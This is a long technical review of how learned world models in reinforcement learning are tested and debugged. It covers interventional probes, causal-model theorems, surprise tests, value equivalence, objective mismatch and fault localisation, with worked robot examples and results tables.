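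This limit applies only to the conditions in the trials. If all 300 crossings took place on a dry floor and half of the coming days are wet, the overall failure rate could still exceed 50 per cent. The trials also have to be independent. If the robot's failures depend on something that lasts all day, such as the state of the floor, ten crossings on each of 30 days are closer to 30 trials than to 300, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent.

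Some actions are too dangerous to test this way. Cutting the balancing robot's motor for ten steps would expose the rival model beyond doubt, but the robot would fall. The engineer can run a milder test, such as cutting the motor for one step with someone ready to catch the robot. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* similarly limits how far the added signal may disturb the output.

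A milder test covers less, however. Predicting the effect of ten steps without the motor from a test of one step requires a model, which is what the test was meant to check. For an action such as driving off a loading dock, the robot can't learn from its own trials, so the evidence must come from a simulator, a cheap copy of the robot or a person who knows about loading docks.

### What good choices under many interventions imply

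In the tests described so far, the tester sets the agent's action and checks the model's prediction. Richens and Everitt instead analyse tests in which the tester changes the environment and watches what the agent chooses. They prove that an agent that chooses well under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, one that gives the right probabilities for interventions as well as passive observation.

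The proof works by finding where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a delivery robot can fit winter tyres before it sets out, when it can't yet see the yard. Fitting them loses the robot 30 points, and crossing wet ground without them loses it 100. The yard is wet only if a sprinkler has run, and the sprinkler wets it 75 per cent of the time. A tester runs the sprinkler on a share α of days, tells the robot what α is, and records whether it fits the tyres.

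Going without tyres costs 75α points on average, so an ideal agent starts fitting them when α reaches 0.4. The tester knows the points but not how well the sprinkler works. From the switch she can calculate it:

30 / (100 × 0.4) = 75%

The agent's choices have revealed a causal fact that nobody told her.

Real agents are not ideal, so Richens and Everitt allow some regret, the average shortfall from the best possible choice. If the robot's regret can be as high as 3 points, it could switch anywhere between α = 0.36 and α = 0.44, and the tester's estimate could range from 68 to 83 per cent. In the theorem, too, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when this is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. With no regret, repeating the procedure on mixtures of interventions recovers every causal link and probability among the variables that influence the agent's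 score. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for choosing well under such changes.

For someone checking a world model, the useful form of the result is the reverse. If an agent chooses according to a model that is wrong about a cause that matters to its score, there is some change to the environment under which it will choose badly. The assumptions behind this are demanding:

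- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its score. Fitting tyres qualifies, since it does not change the weather or the ground. Driving does not, because it moves the robot.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so that some change would alter it.
- The agent is competent under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't see. A local intervention changes a variable according to its own value alone, for example by fixing it, shifting it or flipping it. The set also includes hiding some of the agent's observations.
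- The agent knows which change the tester has made, and the tester knows how the agent's score works.

The result also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the score varies but never its average. Telling the agent about the change does not weaken the conclusion, because coping with unknown changes is harder and requires at least the same knowledge.

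Nobody could run the full set of interventions on a real robot. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent competent under fewer changes would reveal a less complete model. Levine adds that the theorem is about what an observer can infer from the agent's choices, and leaves open whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

The first assumption excludes most of reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. An online commentary, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls it "pretty major", whereas Richens and Everitt thought that it mainly simplified the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions affect the environment, including agents that see only part of the state. In the maze, for example, one agent treats the open gate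 as shut. If we block its usual route and tell it about the block, it has no plan left, even though a ten-step path is open.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that the agent do well on every task and asks only for a low average regret. The tasks are bets. The agent first declares whether an action in a given state will lead to a given next state at most k times in n attempts, or more often than that, and then it has to make the attempts. Suppose a grasp succeeds 60 per cent of the time and n is 100. An ideal agent bets on "more than k" for the 60 values of k from 0 to 59, and on "at most k" from there up. Nayebi's estimate of the probability subtracts a half from that count and divides by n:

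(60 − 0.5) / 100 = 0.595

Taken over all states, actions and next states, the average error of these estimates is at most about

1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Here regret is a share of the best achievable chance of winning the bet. With 10,000 attempts per bet and an average regret of 1 per cent, the first two terms come to about 3 percentage points. The proof requires an environment that the agent observes fully, that does not change, and in which it can get from any state to any other. If choosing an action also amounts to setting it from outside, the recovered probabilities are those of p(s′ | s, do(a)).

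Even perfect knowledge of those probabilities doesn't establish what would have happened in a particular case if the action had been different. Suppose a robot skids on 10 per cent of trips at either speed. The slow and fast skids might occur in the same circumstances or in completely different ones, and tests that set one speed per trip can't distinguish these possibilities, so we can't know whether a particular slow trip that ended in a skid would have gone better at the higher speed. Planning doesn't need the answer, because it compares the chances of future outcomes.

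The average in Nayebi's guarantee matters more to a planner. A maze of 54 squares with four moves in each has 216 combinations of state and action, and the error about the shut gate affects only one of them. An agent could lose every close bet about the gate and still have low average regret.

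## What have interventional tests of recent world models found?

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Donna Vakalis, August 2026) reports one of the most detailed interventional tests of learned world models. In one experiment, the speed of a simulated body could be read from the models' latent states, but the models predicted how an action would change that speed less accurately than if they had predicted no change. Other researchers have tested world models on staged impossible events or trained new policies inside the models. Such tests are still rare, and most use simulators or games.

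### A test in three stages

The first stage of Vakalis's test checks that a linear decoder can read the quantity from real starting states, and the second that it can detect the action's real effect. Only then does the third stage ask whether the model's own rollout reproduces that effect. Each stage gives an R² score, where 1 is perfect. For the effect of an action, the score is roughly

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of predicting no effect)

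If a push moves a box 10 centimetres and the model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15²/10² = −1.25. A score below zero means the model's prediction is less accurate than predicting that the push does nothing.

### Readable speed, wrong effects

The main experiment used Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and LeWorldModel, a small latent world model that learns from images and actions, without rewards (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). Vakalis tested three versions trained on Cheetah and examined the speed of the runner's body five time steps after a change in its motor commands.

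The table gives the scores from this experiment and two later ones. PreJEPA is a second design, and Finger Spin is a task in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object.

| Task and design | Reading the starting state | Reading the real effect | Predicting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
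| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, the squared error of LeWorldModel's predicted effects was 4.4 to 7.3 times that of predicting no effect. Most of the latent state still changed in roughly the right way. Vakalis measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and real changes in the whole latent state, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, and found values of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that the decoder converts to speed was almost unrelated to the real change in speed, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

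These two faults nearly account for the scores. If predicted effects are unrelated to the real ones and g times as large, their squared error is 1 + g² times the squared error from predicting no effect, so R² is −g². For g between 1.7 and 2.6, R² is between −2.9 and −6.8, close to the measured range.

A predicted latent state can look right even when the speed it encodes is wrong. Suppose an action changes the latent state by 10 units in a direction that encodes posture and by 1 unit in a direction that encodes speed. If a model predicts changes of 10 and −2, its prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real change, so a test that compared whole latent states would rate it highly. But the predicted change in speed has the wrong sign and is twice as large as the real one.

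The decoder was inaccurate on Cheetah, accounting for only 13 to 20 per cent of the variation in the effects even from the real outcomes. That can't explain scores as low as −6, because the same decoder scored above zero on the real outcomes of the same actions. It may have decoded the predicted states wrongly if they were unlike anything the encoder produces, as happened with the less accurate model in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*. In that case, LeWorldModel's planner could also go wrong, since it compares predicted latent states with the encoded image of a goal.

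### Milder and uneven failures

PreJEPA puts a trained predictor on top of a frozen image encoder. All five of its versions predicted that the action would have almost no effect, and none made the large errors seen in LeWorldModel. The best version's squared error was only about 6 per cent lower than that of predicting no effect at all. All five were reliably worse than the decoder's reading of the real outcomes.

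Shrinking may harm a planner less than the R² score suggests. A model that shrank every effect to a tenth of its real size would still rank the actions correctly, but the ranking would be useless if the predicted effects were unrelated to the real ones. R² penalises both faults, so we would need a planning test to tell how much PreJEPA's errors matter.

On Finger Spin, the quantity was how fast the hinge turned. The three trained copies of LeWorldModel had the same design but different random seeds. One did much worse than predicting no effect, while the other two captured part of the real effect. A good result for one copy is therefore weak evidence about another, even if only the random seed differs.

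The test conditions also affect the results. On another set of starting states, the LeWorldModel versions for Cheetah failed the second stage for actions typical of a trained policy, so Vakalis drew no conclusion about their predictions under those conditions.

### A falling return with flat reward error

Vakalis also examined TD-MPC2, a planning agent that trains its latent state to predict rewards and values. Its developers released five sizes of the model, all trained the same way. Vakalis used a coarser test on these, decoding several physical quantities from the predicted state and comparing them with the real outcome of the same actions.

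On Cheetah, models with larger errors on this test earned lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Their reward-prediction errors were all small, between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, had almost the lowest reward-prediction error but the largest error on physical quantities, and its return collapsed, which monitoring reward-prediction error alone would not have predicted.

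This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only five models, all trained with the same method and compared on one task. With five models, a rank correlation of −0.90 means that the ranking by return is the exact reverse of the ranking by error, except that two neighbouring models are swapped. If return and error were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur one time in twelve.

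Checking the models against the Bellman equation was also a poor substitute for the physical test. The ranking of the five models by how far they violated the Bellman equation correlated only weakly (0.30) with their ranking by errors on physical quantities. When Vakalis restricted the physical test to the quantities that matter for value, the two rankings were identical. The Bellman ranking therefore missed errors in quantities that the value function does not constrain.

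Training on rewards did not prevent such errors in TD-MPC2. On the coarser test, LeWorldModel, which was trained without rewards, had an error of 0.38 on Cheetah, compared with 0.84 for a TD-MPC2 model trained only on that task. The comparison is rough because the two designs take different inputs and Vakalis had only one TD-MPC2 model of each kind.

LeWorldModel could do well here and so badly on the three-stage test because this coarser test scores the predicted outcome of each action, while the three-stage test scores the predicted difference between the outcomes of two actions. Suppose a runner would reach 5.2 metres per second with one push and 5.0 with another. A model that predicts 5.0 and 5.2 respectively is off by only about 4 per cent on each outcome, but it reverses the difference, which a planner needs to choose the better push.

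### Disagreement near the data and away from it

The five PreJEPA versions also served as an ensemble. For actions typical of a trained policy, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the prediction error. For random actions, which were further from the support of the training data, the correlation was 0.03 (95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.08). An engineer could therefore use disagreement to rank predictions by reliability for familiar actions, but it was almost useless for unfamiliar ones.

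Vakalis tried to repair this by averaging disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The combined score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone for PreJEPA, but the same formula did slightly worse than disagreement alone for new versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. Across a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, disagreement alone correlated with error at 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel, so the figure of 0.03 isn't necessarily typical of all ensembles.

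PreJEPA's rollouts also moved towards the training data, and the predicted outcomes of different actions were closer together than the real outcomes. This resembles the drift to familiar states that Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer, but the results did not meet the criterion Vakalis had set in advance for such an attractor.

### How far the results reach

The three-stage results come from a single author and cover two simulated tasks, with one quantity in each and a horizon of five steps. Of the 32 systems Vakalis reviewed, only one family, PreJEPA, met every original condition for the test. The test produced no verdict for three further TD-MPC2 models, because all 24 combinations of model, starting states and action size stopped at the first or second stage. Vakalis did not test whether models with better third-stage scores lead to better plans.

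Dreamer has not been tested this way. In a trained DreamerV3 agent, the decoder could reliably read the quantity only from the scores that set the probabilities of each latent state. The rollout uses the sampled latent state and the recurrent memory instead, so Vakalis did not run the intervention.

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DreamerV3 and two other world models, DIAMOND and STORM, by changing the model's internal state rather than the world. At one step of a free-running rollout, they replaced part of the internal state with the version computed from the real observation, then let the model continue without further correction. If the only fault were a wrong state at that step, later predictions should stay corrected.

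In one example from CoinRun, a platform game, the replacement raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72 to 96 per cent. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in the uncorrected rollout. The correction improved the next eight predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, but in six of them the average gain was smaller than the immediate one. The models' own transitions therefore often degrade a corrected state. But Yao and colleagues replaced only part of the state, so errors in the rest may also have contributed to the decline.

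### Surprise at impossible events

A less demanding kind of test shows the model an impossible event and checks whether the model's prediction error rises. Developmental psychologists use the same idea with infants and call it violation of expectation.

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel in three simulated tasks: moving a dot between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a robot arm. Partway through some episodes, they made one or more objects jump to a random place. In others, they changed an object's colour. They measured surprise as the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next observation. The jump raised surprise significantly in all three tasks, while the colour change had a weaker effect that was not significant. Two other latent models also reacted to the jump in the first two tasks, but neither did so consistently in the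 cube task.

Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, altered recorded clips instead. They either gave the model an action from a different clip, or kept the prediction and replaced the real outcome with one from a different clip. Their surprise ratio is

ratio = (error on the altered clip) / (error on the original clip)

A ratio of 1 means that the model's errors do not distinguish the altered clip from the real one. The study compared LeWorldModel with AC-MTM, a variant that is also trained to make its latent states reveal which action was taken.

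| Task | Design | Ratio, wrong action | Ratio, wrong outcome | Goals reached by planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | LeWorldModel | 152 | 1,246 | 93% |
| Block | AC-MTM | 10 | 40 | 87% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 274 | 835 | 66% |
| Cube | AC-MTM | 82 | 434 | 79% |

In every case, at least 99.95 per cent of the altered clips had higher errors than the originals. This rules out a model that ignores its actions and an encoder that gives every image the same latent state. But the ratio of the two errors is a poor way to choose between models. On the cube task, AC-MTM had the lower ratios but reached more goals. Boylan and Hokamp warn against comparing models this way because a model with a very small error on ordinary clips can have an enormous ratio without having better dynamics.

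A high ratio is also compatible with a wrong prediction of what an action does. Consider again the model that predicts a change of 10 units in posture and −2 in speed, when the real change is 10 and 1. Its squared error on the real clip is

(10 − 10)² + (1 + 2)² = 9

If the tester substitutes the opposite action, the model predicts −10 and 2, and the squared error becomes

(10 + 10)² + (1 − 2)² = 401

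The surprise ratio is 45, even though the model predicts the opposite of the real effect on speed. If an object jumps and the latent state moves by 100 units, the ratio is above 1,000. The calculation includes the real outcome through the error on the original clip, but the ratio can be high whether or not that error is acceptable.

LeWorldModel passed both kinds of surprise test but failed Vakalis's test on Cheetah. These results come from separately trained copies on different tasks, so they don't prove that a single network can pass the surprise tests and fail Vakalis's, but they do show that an engineer can't infer one result from the other. Even a crude model can detect a jump across a room, while a planner often has to choose between actions whose effects differ only slightly.

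### Robot videos, hidden events and Pong

Video models that act as robot simulators must get a longer chain of predictions right. The supplied action should move the robot correctly, and the robot's movement should then have the right effect on the objects around it. Co, Hu and colleagues built *WorldSimProbe* (2026) to intervene at points along this chain. Its five groups of tests range from the calibration of small movements to the dynamics of contact with objects. Testing these steps separately helps to locate a fault. If the gripper goes to the wrong place, the action has failed to control the robot. The model has simulated the interaction wrongly if the gripper closes correctly on a cup and lifts, but the cup stays on the table.

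A robot can also look away from something that is still changing. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026), Jinpeng Lu and colleagues test this case with WRBench. They treat a camera movement as an intervention on what the model can see. They score six dimensions, including whether the camera moved as requested and whether the scene is consistent when it comes back into view. They calibrate the automatic scores against human judgements.

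According to *Persistent Computational State* (2026), WRBench covers 23 models and 9,600 videos. The characteristic failure is that the modelled world stops changing when the camera turns away. If a ball is rolling towards the edge of a table when the camera turns away, it should be on the floor when the camera returns, but such a model would show it where it was last seen. A robot that looks away from a moving forklift similarly needs to predict where the forklift will be when it looks back.

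*Persistent Computational State* attributes this kind of memory failure partly to the software that runs the models, which discards information they would need later. If so, fixing some of the failures would require changing that software rather than training the models more. WRBench's camera movements do not test whether a model predicts the effects of a robot's own actions on objects.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) shows that a successful agent can contain a poor world model. Yukuan Lu and colleagues reproduced five published agents, froze their world models, and generated rollouts with a policy trained independently of each model. All five models made visible mistakes. Balls disappeared, moved wrongly or interacted with the paddle in ways the game does not allow.

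The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. The score is the difference in points, which ranges from −21 to 21 because a game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points.

| Agent | Original agent's score | New policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
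| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents won easily, but all five new policies lost, and STORM's new policy lost every point. This is likely because the original agents learned their policies and models together. As each policy changed, the agent played the real game again, and the new data corrected the model in the situations the policy now reached. A new policy behaves differently from the start and gets no such corrections, so it can learn to rely on the model's mistakes.

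Yukuan Lu and colleagues also tried a training method that gives extra weight to the parts of the image that matter for the task. With the same recorded data, it improved the policies learned in four of the five models. But Pong is a simple game, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other tasks.

### How rarely researchers run such tests

Yu and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate world models and sorted the evidence into eight levels:

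| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does the output look realistic? |
| 1 | Does it match a recording that the model did not train on? |
| 2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? |
| 3 | Does it obey everyday physics? |
| 4 | Does changing the action produce the correct change in the outcome? |
| 5 | Are the predicted rewards, values and successes right? |
| 6 | Does the model rank a fixed set of policies as the real environment does? |
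| 7 | Does using the model lead to better decisions? |

Yu and colleagues regard level 4 as a strong candidate for the minimum that a model for decision-making should meet, because it is the first level that tests interventions. A model can do well on a high level and badly on a lower one, or the reverse. For example, some latent models plan successfully without producing any images. Yu and colleagues also cite WorldArena, a benchmark that ranked models by the quality of their generated videos and by how useful those videos were for control, and found that the two rankings differed.

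An agent's success (Level 7) is the most direct evidence that its world model is useful, but it is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on the agent's reward model, its planner and the data it collects. For example, four of the Pong agents played well even though their world models worked poorly for training a new policy.

The survey's two main tables list about forty works that plausibly claim to help with decisions. These works report levels 1 and 7 most often, and many report only those two. About a dozen report level 6. At least ten report something at level 4, but that level is broad. It includes measures of whether the generated images change when the action does, which is a weaker test than comparing the change with what the same actions do in reality.

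Yu and colleagues found that essentially none of these works reported the exploitability gap, but they counted only the measures recorded in their tables, so they could have missed a result in a paper's appendix. The Pong study, which appeared a month after their survey, comes close to reporting this gap. However, it compares two sets of real scores, so it shows how badly the new policies played but not what scores the models had predicted for them.

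## Which errors matter, and what should follow a failed check?

A failed check shows that a model has an error, but all learned models have errors, and some are harmless. A warehouse robot can deliver boxes well even if its model mispredicts the flicker of a lamp. Before repairing the model, an engineer has to find out whether the error affects the robot's choices and which part of the system it comes from.

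### Wrong models that plan perfectly

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact condition under which a wrong model is good enough. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v for a policy π is

(T v)(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)]

where the average is over the actions that π takes in s and the next states s′ that follow. Write T̂ for the same update computed with the learned model. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

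T̂ v = T v for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose a robot can take corridor A or corridor B. Corridor A leads to dock 1 or dock 2 with equal probability, and both docks are worth 10. Corridor B leads to dock 3, which is worth 4. The model predicts that corridor A always leads to dock 1, so it names the wrong dock half the time. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, the updates for corridor A are

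truth: 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 9

model: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Both give 3.6 for corridor B. The robot takes corridor A and receives the reward its model predicted, so a perfect model would not improve the robot's choice.

Adding policies or functions to the two sets leaves fewer value-equivalent models, and with all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail to select a value-equivalent model even when the class contains one, because it uses the model's limited capacity to fit everything in the log. In their experiments with a grid of four rooms and a ball-catching game, models with limited capacity led to better policies when trained for value equivalence than when trained by maximum likelihood, especially under the tightest limits.

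A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposed a condition that needs no set of functions. Each policy in Π must have the same value in the model as in the environment. Even if Π contains every policy, many wrong models can meet this condition, because a feature that never affects the return, such as the lamp, can behave in any way. An optimal policy for any of these models is also optimal in the environment. This guarantee still holds if Π contains only deterministic policies, as long as it contains all of them.

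### Accurate models that plan badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that training chooses the model with the highest likelihood, while the controller that uses the model is meant to earn a high reward. They called this difference objective mismatch. They compared likelihood and reward across 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated runner. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert behaviour tended to earn higher reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole state space.

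They then altered one cart-pole model to lower the controller's reward without making the model's likelihood worse. Changing only the last layer, about 1 per cent of the parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98, while the likelihood on the agent's own data improved slightly. The altered model's plans looked much like the original's except around one moment, when a small error changed the outcome.

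MuZero, an agent that matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi, is the best-known attempt to train a model for the way it will be used. Training starts from a recorded state and runs the model forward with the recorded actions. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with a target built from later rewards, and the predicted policy with the result of a search. The objective doesn't require the latent state to match the next observation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this approach a "task-relevant misspecification", since it allows errors that don't affect values.

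In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether such training produces value equivalence, using 80 agents trained on the deterministic games Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The models predicted the return of the agent's own behaviour almost perfectly over a few steps, but the error grew with the length of the rollout and was larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave poor estimates of the value of the better policies that the same agent learned later.

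MuZero's search favours actions to which a policy network assigns high probability. When He and colleagues removed that preference and judged plans by rollouts in the learned model, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true model. The policy network therefore seems to keep the search near actions for which the model is accurate, which would limit how much planning can improve on what the agent already does. These results cover three games and one training method, and agents with additional training objectives may have better models.

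### When a harmless error starts to matter

Whether the model's error matters in the docks example depends on the robot's goal. Suppose the building and the model stay the same, but a parcel must now go to dock 2, so dock 1 is worth nothing. Corridor A is truly worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but the model predicts 0, so the robot takes corridor B for 3.6. *VPFlow* (2026), which describes a planner for imperfect world models, defines two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if the value function rates them equally for that goal. States that are equivalent for one goal may therefore need to be told apart for another.

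Whether an error is harmless also depends on which policies are being compared. The maze agent's model shows an open gate as shut, but it gives the right value for every policy that never tries the gate, so it is properly value equivalent for that set. The best policy goes through the gate, so it is outside the set. Grimm and colleagues make the general point that if Π leaves out a single deterministic policy and that policy is the only optimal one, planning can miss it.

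Third, the protection can lapse when the environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable while an agent has one task, but becomes critical when its surroundings change.

The training reward may leave out safety goals. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes information sufficient for the task from information sufficient for safety, because two histories can predict the same reward but require different actions. If people in the aisles never affected the logged rewards, a model trained only on those rewards could be value equivalent for the logged task and still dangerous in use.

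An engineer who wants to leave an error uncorrected should therefore write down the goals and policies for which it is harmless, so that her colleagues know when to reconsider the decision. For the docks, she might write "any parcel that either dock accepts".

### Finding the faulty part

If the error does matter, she can locate it by elimination. She replaces one learned part at a time with its true counterpart and recalculates the prediction. This requires a simulator or a well-instrumented site. Suppose a plan has a predicted return of 9.0 and a true return of 3.0, and the substitutions give these illustrative results:

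| Part replaced | Predicted return | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Encoder's reading of the current image | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Whole starting state, including memory | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| Transitions | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Reward function | 8.7 | 5.7 |

The error here comes from the transitions. If replacing the whole starting state had removed the error but supplying a correct reading of the image had not, the error would probably have come from the memory. If no substitution had helped and the predicted return had been right, she would have looked at how the robot carried out the plan.

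Two faults can hide each other. Suppose the encoder places the robot 10 centimetres too far left, and the transition model then moves it 10 centimetres too far right. The predicted endpoint is correct, and repairing either part alone makes it wrong by 10 centimetres. The tester should therefore also start with all the true parts and swap in only one learned part at a time, so that each fault produces an error by itself.

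Substituting a true part into the model can also mislead if that part receives inputs that never occur in reality. In Shooter, for example, the correct reward function gave no points for the malformed explosions in the model's rollouts, so using it would not have removed the error.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used substitution on an agent that does household tasks in a text game. The agent proposed four actions, a world model predicted what the agent would see after each, and a value function rated the predicted states. The table shows how often the agent completed the task in 274 games.

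| How the agent chose among its proposals | Success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Value of the predicted next state | 66.4% |
| Value of the true next state | 70.4% |
| True next observation, but the old list of available actions | 65.3% |
| True next observation, without newly revealed objects | 59.1% |

Perfect one-step predictions would have added only 4 percentage points. The standard errors for the two gains over voting were 2.5 and 2.8 points, so even that difference is uncertain. The predicted states also included the old action list, which, judging by the fourth row, could account for the whole difference. The world model was exactly right for 99.7 per cent of observations that followed from what the agent had seen, but for only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects.

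Even when given the true next states, the agent failed in three games out of ten, so better transitions would not have fixed most of its failures. The value function was one weak point. It correctly ranked only 57 per cent of the 195 pairs of actions whose estimated chances of success differed.

A fault can also lie in the training objective. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that training with MuZero's objective can produce wrong values even when the true environment replaces the learned model. Suppose an action leads to state X, worth 0, or state Y, worth 10, with equal probability. Training draws one next state from the model and another, independently, from the environment, then adjusts the value of the first to match the value of the second. Whichever state the model draws, the environment's state is equally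 likely to be X or Y, so training moves both values towards 5. The average is right, but an agent that can choose between X and Y no longer has a reason to prefer Y.

The problem arises only when the model makes random draws, and most agents of this kind use deterministic models. Voelcker and colleagues recommend a corrected objective for random models and a separate, standard update for the values.

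Once the engineer knows that the transitions are wrong, she needs to find out why. She can add trials from the failing situations to the training data, refit the model, and test it on further trials from the same situations. If the refitted model predicts both old and new cases well, the problem was the original data. If it can fit the new cases only by getting the old ones wrong, as the straight-line model of stopping distance does, the model class is too narrow.

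### When a surprising observation may be false

All of this assumes that the observation was right and the prediction wrong, but a faulty observation, such as one from a camera dazzled by the sun, also produces surprise. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) built agents that handle such conflicts by trusting the model's prediction over the observation.

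Their main experiments used DreamerV3. They measured Bayesian surprise, here the shift that a new observation causes in the predicted distribution of latent states. For an agent with several sensors, the procedure works as follows:

1. Compute the surprise with each sensor alone.
2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Remove them one after another in that order, and recompute the surprise each time.
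4. Act on the latent state with the lowest surprise.

During training, the researchers hid sensors at random so that a missing sensor would not itself be surprising. They then corrupted the sensors in two simulators, CARLA for driving and Safety Gymnasium for navigation among hazards. In CARLA they corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, jitter or delay, and always left at least one intact. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to zero or below, while the agent with the new procedure usually lost only a little. Every agent did worse with delayed images.

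An agent with one sensor has no other sensor to switch to. In this case, the procedure rejected an image if the model's reconstruction of it was worse than usual by more than five standard deviations. The agent then relied on the model's predictions alone until an acceptable image arrived. In a four-lane driving task, this agent scored highest under all five kinds of corruption.

The researchers also tried other rejection rules on that task, with 75 per cent of the images corrupted. A classifier trained to spot one type of random noise scored 572 on that type but −466 on jitter and −578 on glare. Rejecting images by surprise scored 242 on the noise, 72 on jitter and 100 on glare. Scores varied widely between episodes, but the comparison suggests that surprise is attractive because it doesn't require a list of possible faults.

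Zollicoffer and colleagues (CVPR Findings, 2026) also tested the idea on the video model Cosmos. When 75 per cent of the input frames were corrupted, rejecting bad frames raised a video quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. That score measures qualities such as sharpness and smooth motion, not whether the predicted events are right.

The same rule can protect a wrong model from correction. Suppose a warehouse robot's wheels turn far enough to move it 1 metre, but they slip on a wet floor and it moves only 0.6 metres. The wheel counter reports 1 metre, as the model predicted, while a ceiling camera correctly reports 0.6. The rule keeps the wheel counter's reading because it agrees with the model, and discards the camera's. If the robot retrains on the accepted readings, its model will not learn to account for the slip.

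In a similar test from the paper, the researchers reprogrammed some cows in Crafter, a survival game, to attack the player. The agent did better when it ignored surprising representations of the scene, even though the surprise came from a real change in the game. Ignoring the surprise can keep an agent's behavior stable if it isn't learning, but a learning agent needs to record that some cows now attack.

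Always trusting the observation is no safer. Domberg and Schildbach retrained robots after an alarm, and the robots adapted to real changes. But retraining in response to a broken camera would teach the model to predict the camera's faulty images.

Four kinds of evidence help to tell the cases apart:

- **Independent sensors.** Suppose the model is wrong in 1 per cent of situations, and each of two sensors fails in 1 per cent, independently. If one sensor contradicts the model, either explanation is equally likely. If both report the same contradiction, a double failure has a chance of only 1 in 10,000, so a model error is at least 100 times as likely. Two cameras facing the same sun are not independent.
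- **Repetition.** A model error tends to recur in the same situation, even with another sensor or another robot. A sensor fault tends to follow the sensor around the building. A window that dazzles the camera every afternoon would be an exception.
- **Dependence on the action.** If the engineer varies the motor command at random, a wrong model of the motor produces errors that vary with the command. A cracked lens produces errors even when the robot stands still. Motion blur is harder to classify, because it also grows with speed.
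- **What happens next.** After a brief sensor glitch, observations return to the path that the model predicted earlier. After a real deviation, a rollout restarted from the surprising observation predicts the following ones better.

A robot often has to act before this evidence arrives. It can rely on its predictions briefly, slow down, and save the rejected readings for later analysis. Zollicoffer and colleagues likewise suggest a conservative response, such as pulling over. A rising share of rejected readings in one place, or after one action, is a reason to suspect the model.

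### Repairing the model or limiting the harm

Misspecification can mean that the model class excludes the truth or that the data fit several models. A response may suit one form and do nothing for the other:

| Response | Class excludes the truth | Data fit several models |
|---|---|---|
| Replan more often | Limits harm | Limits harm |
| Shorten rollouts | Limits harm | Limits harm |
| Penalise uncertain plans | Limits harm where models disagree | Limits harm where models disagree |
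| Train on the model's own rollouts | Finds a more useful wrong model | Little effect |
| Collect new data | Moves the error | Repairs it, if the data separate the models |
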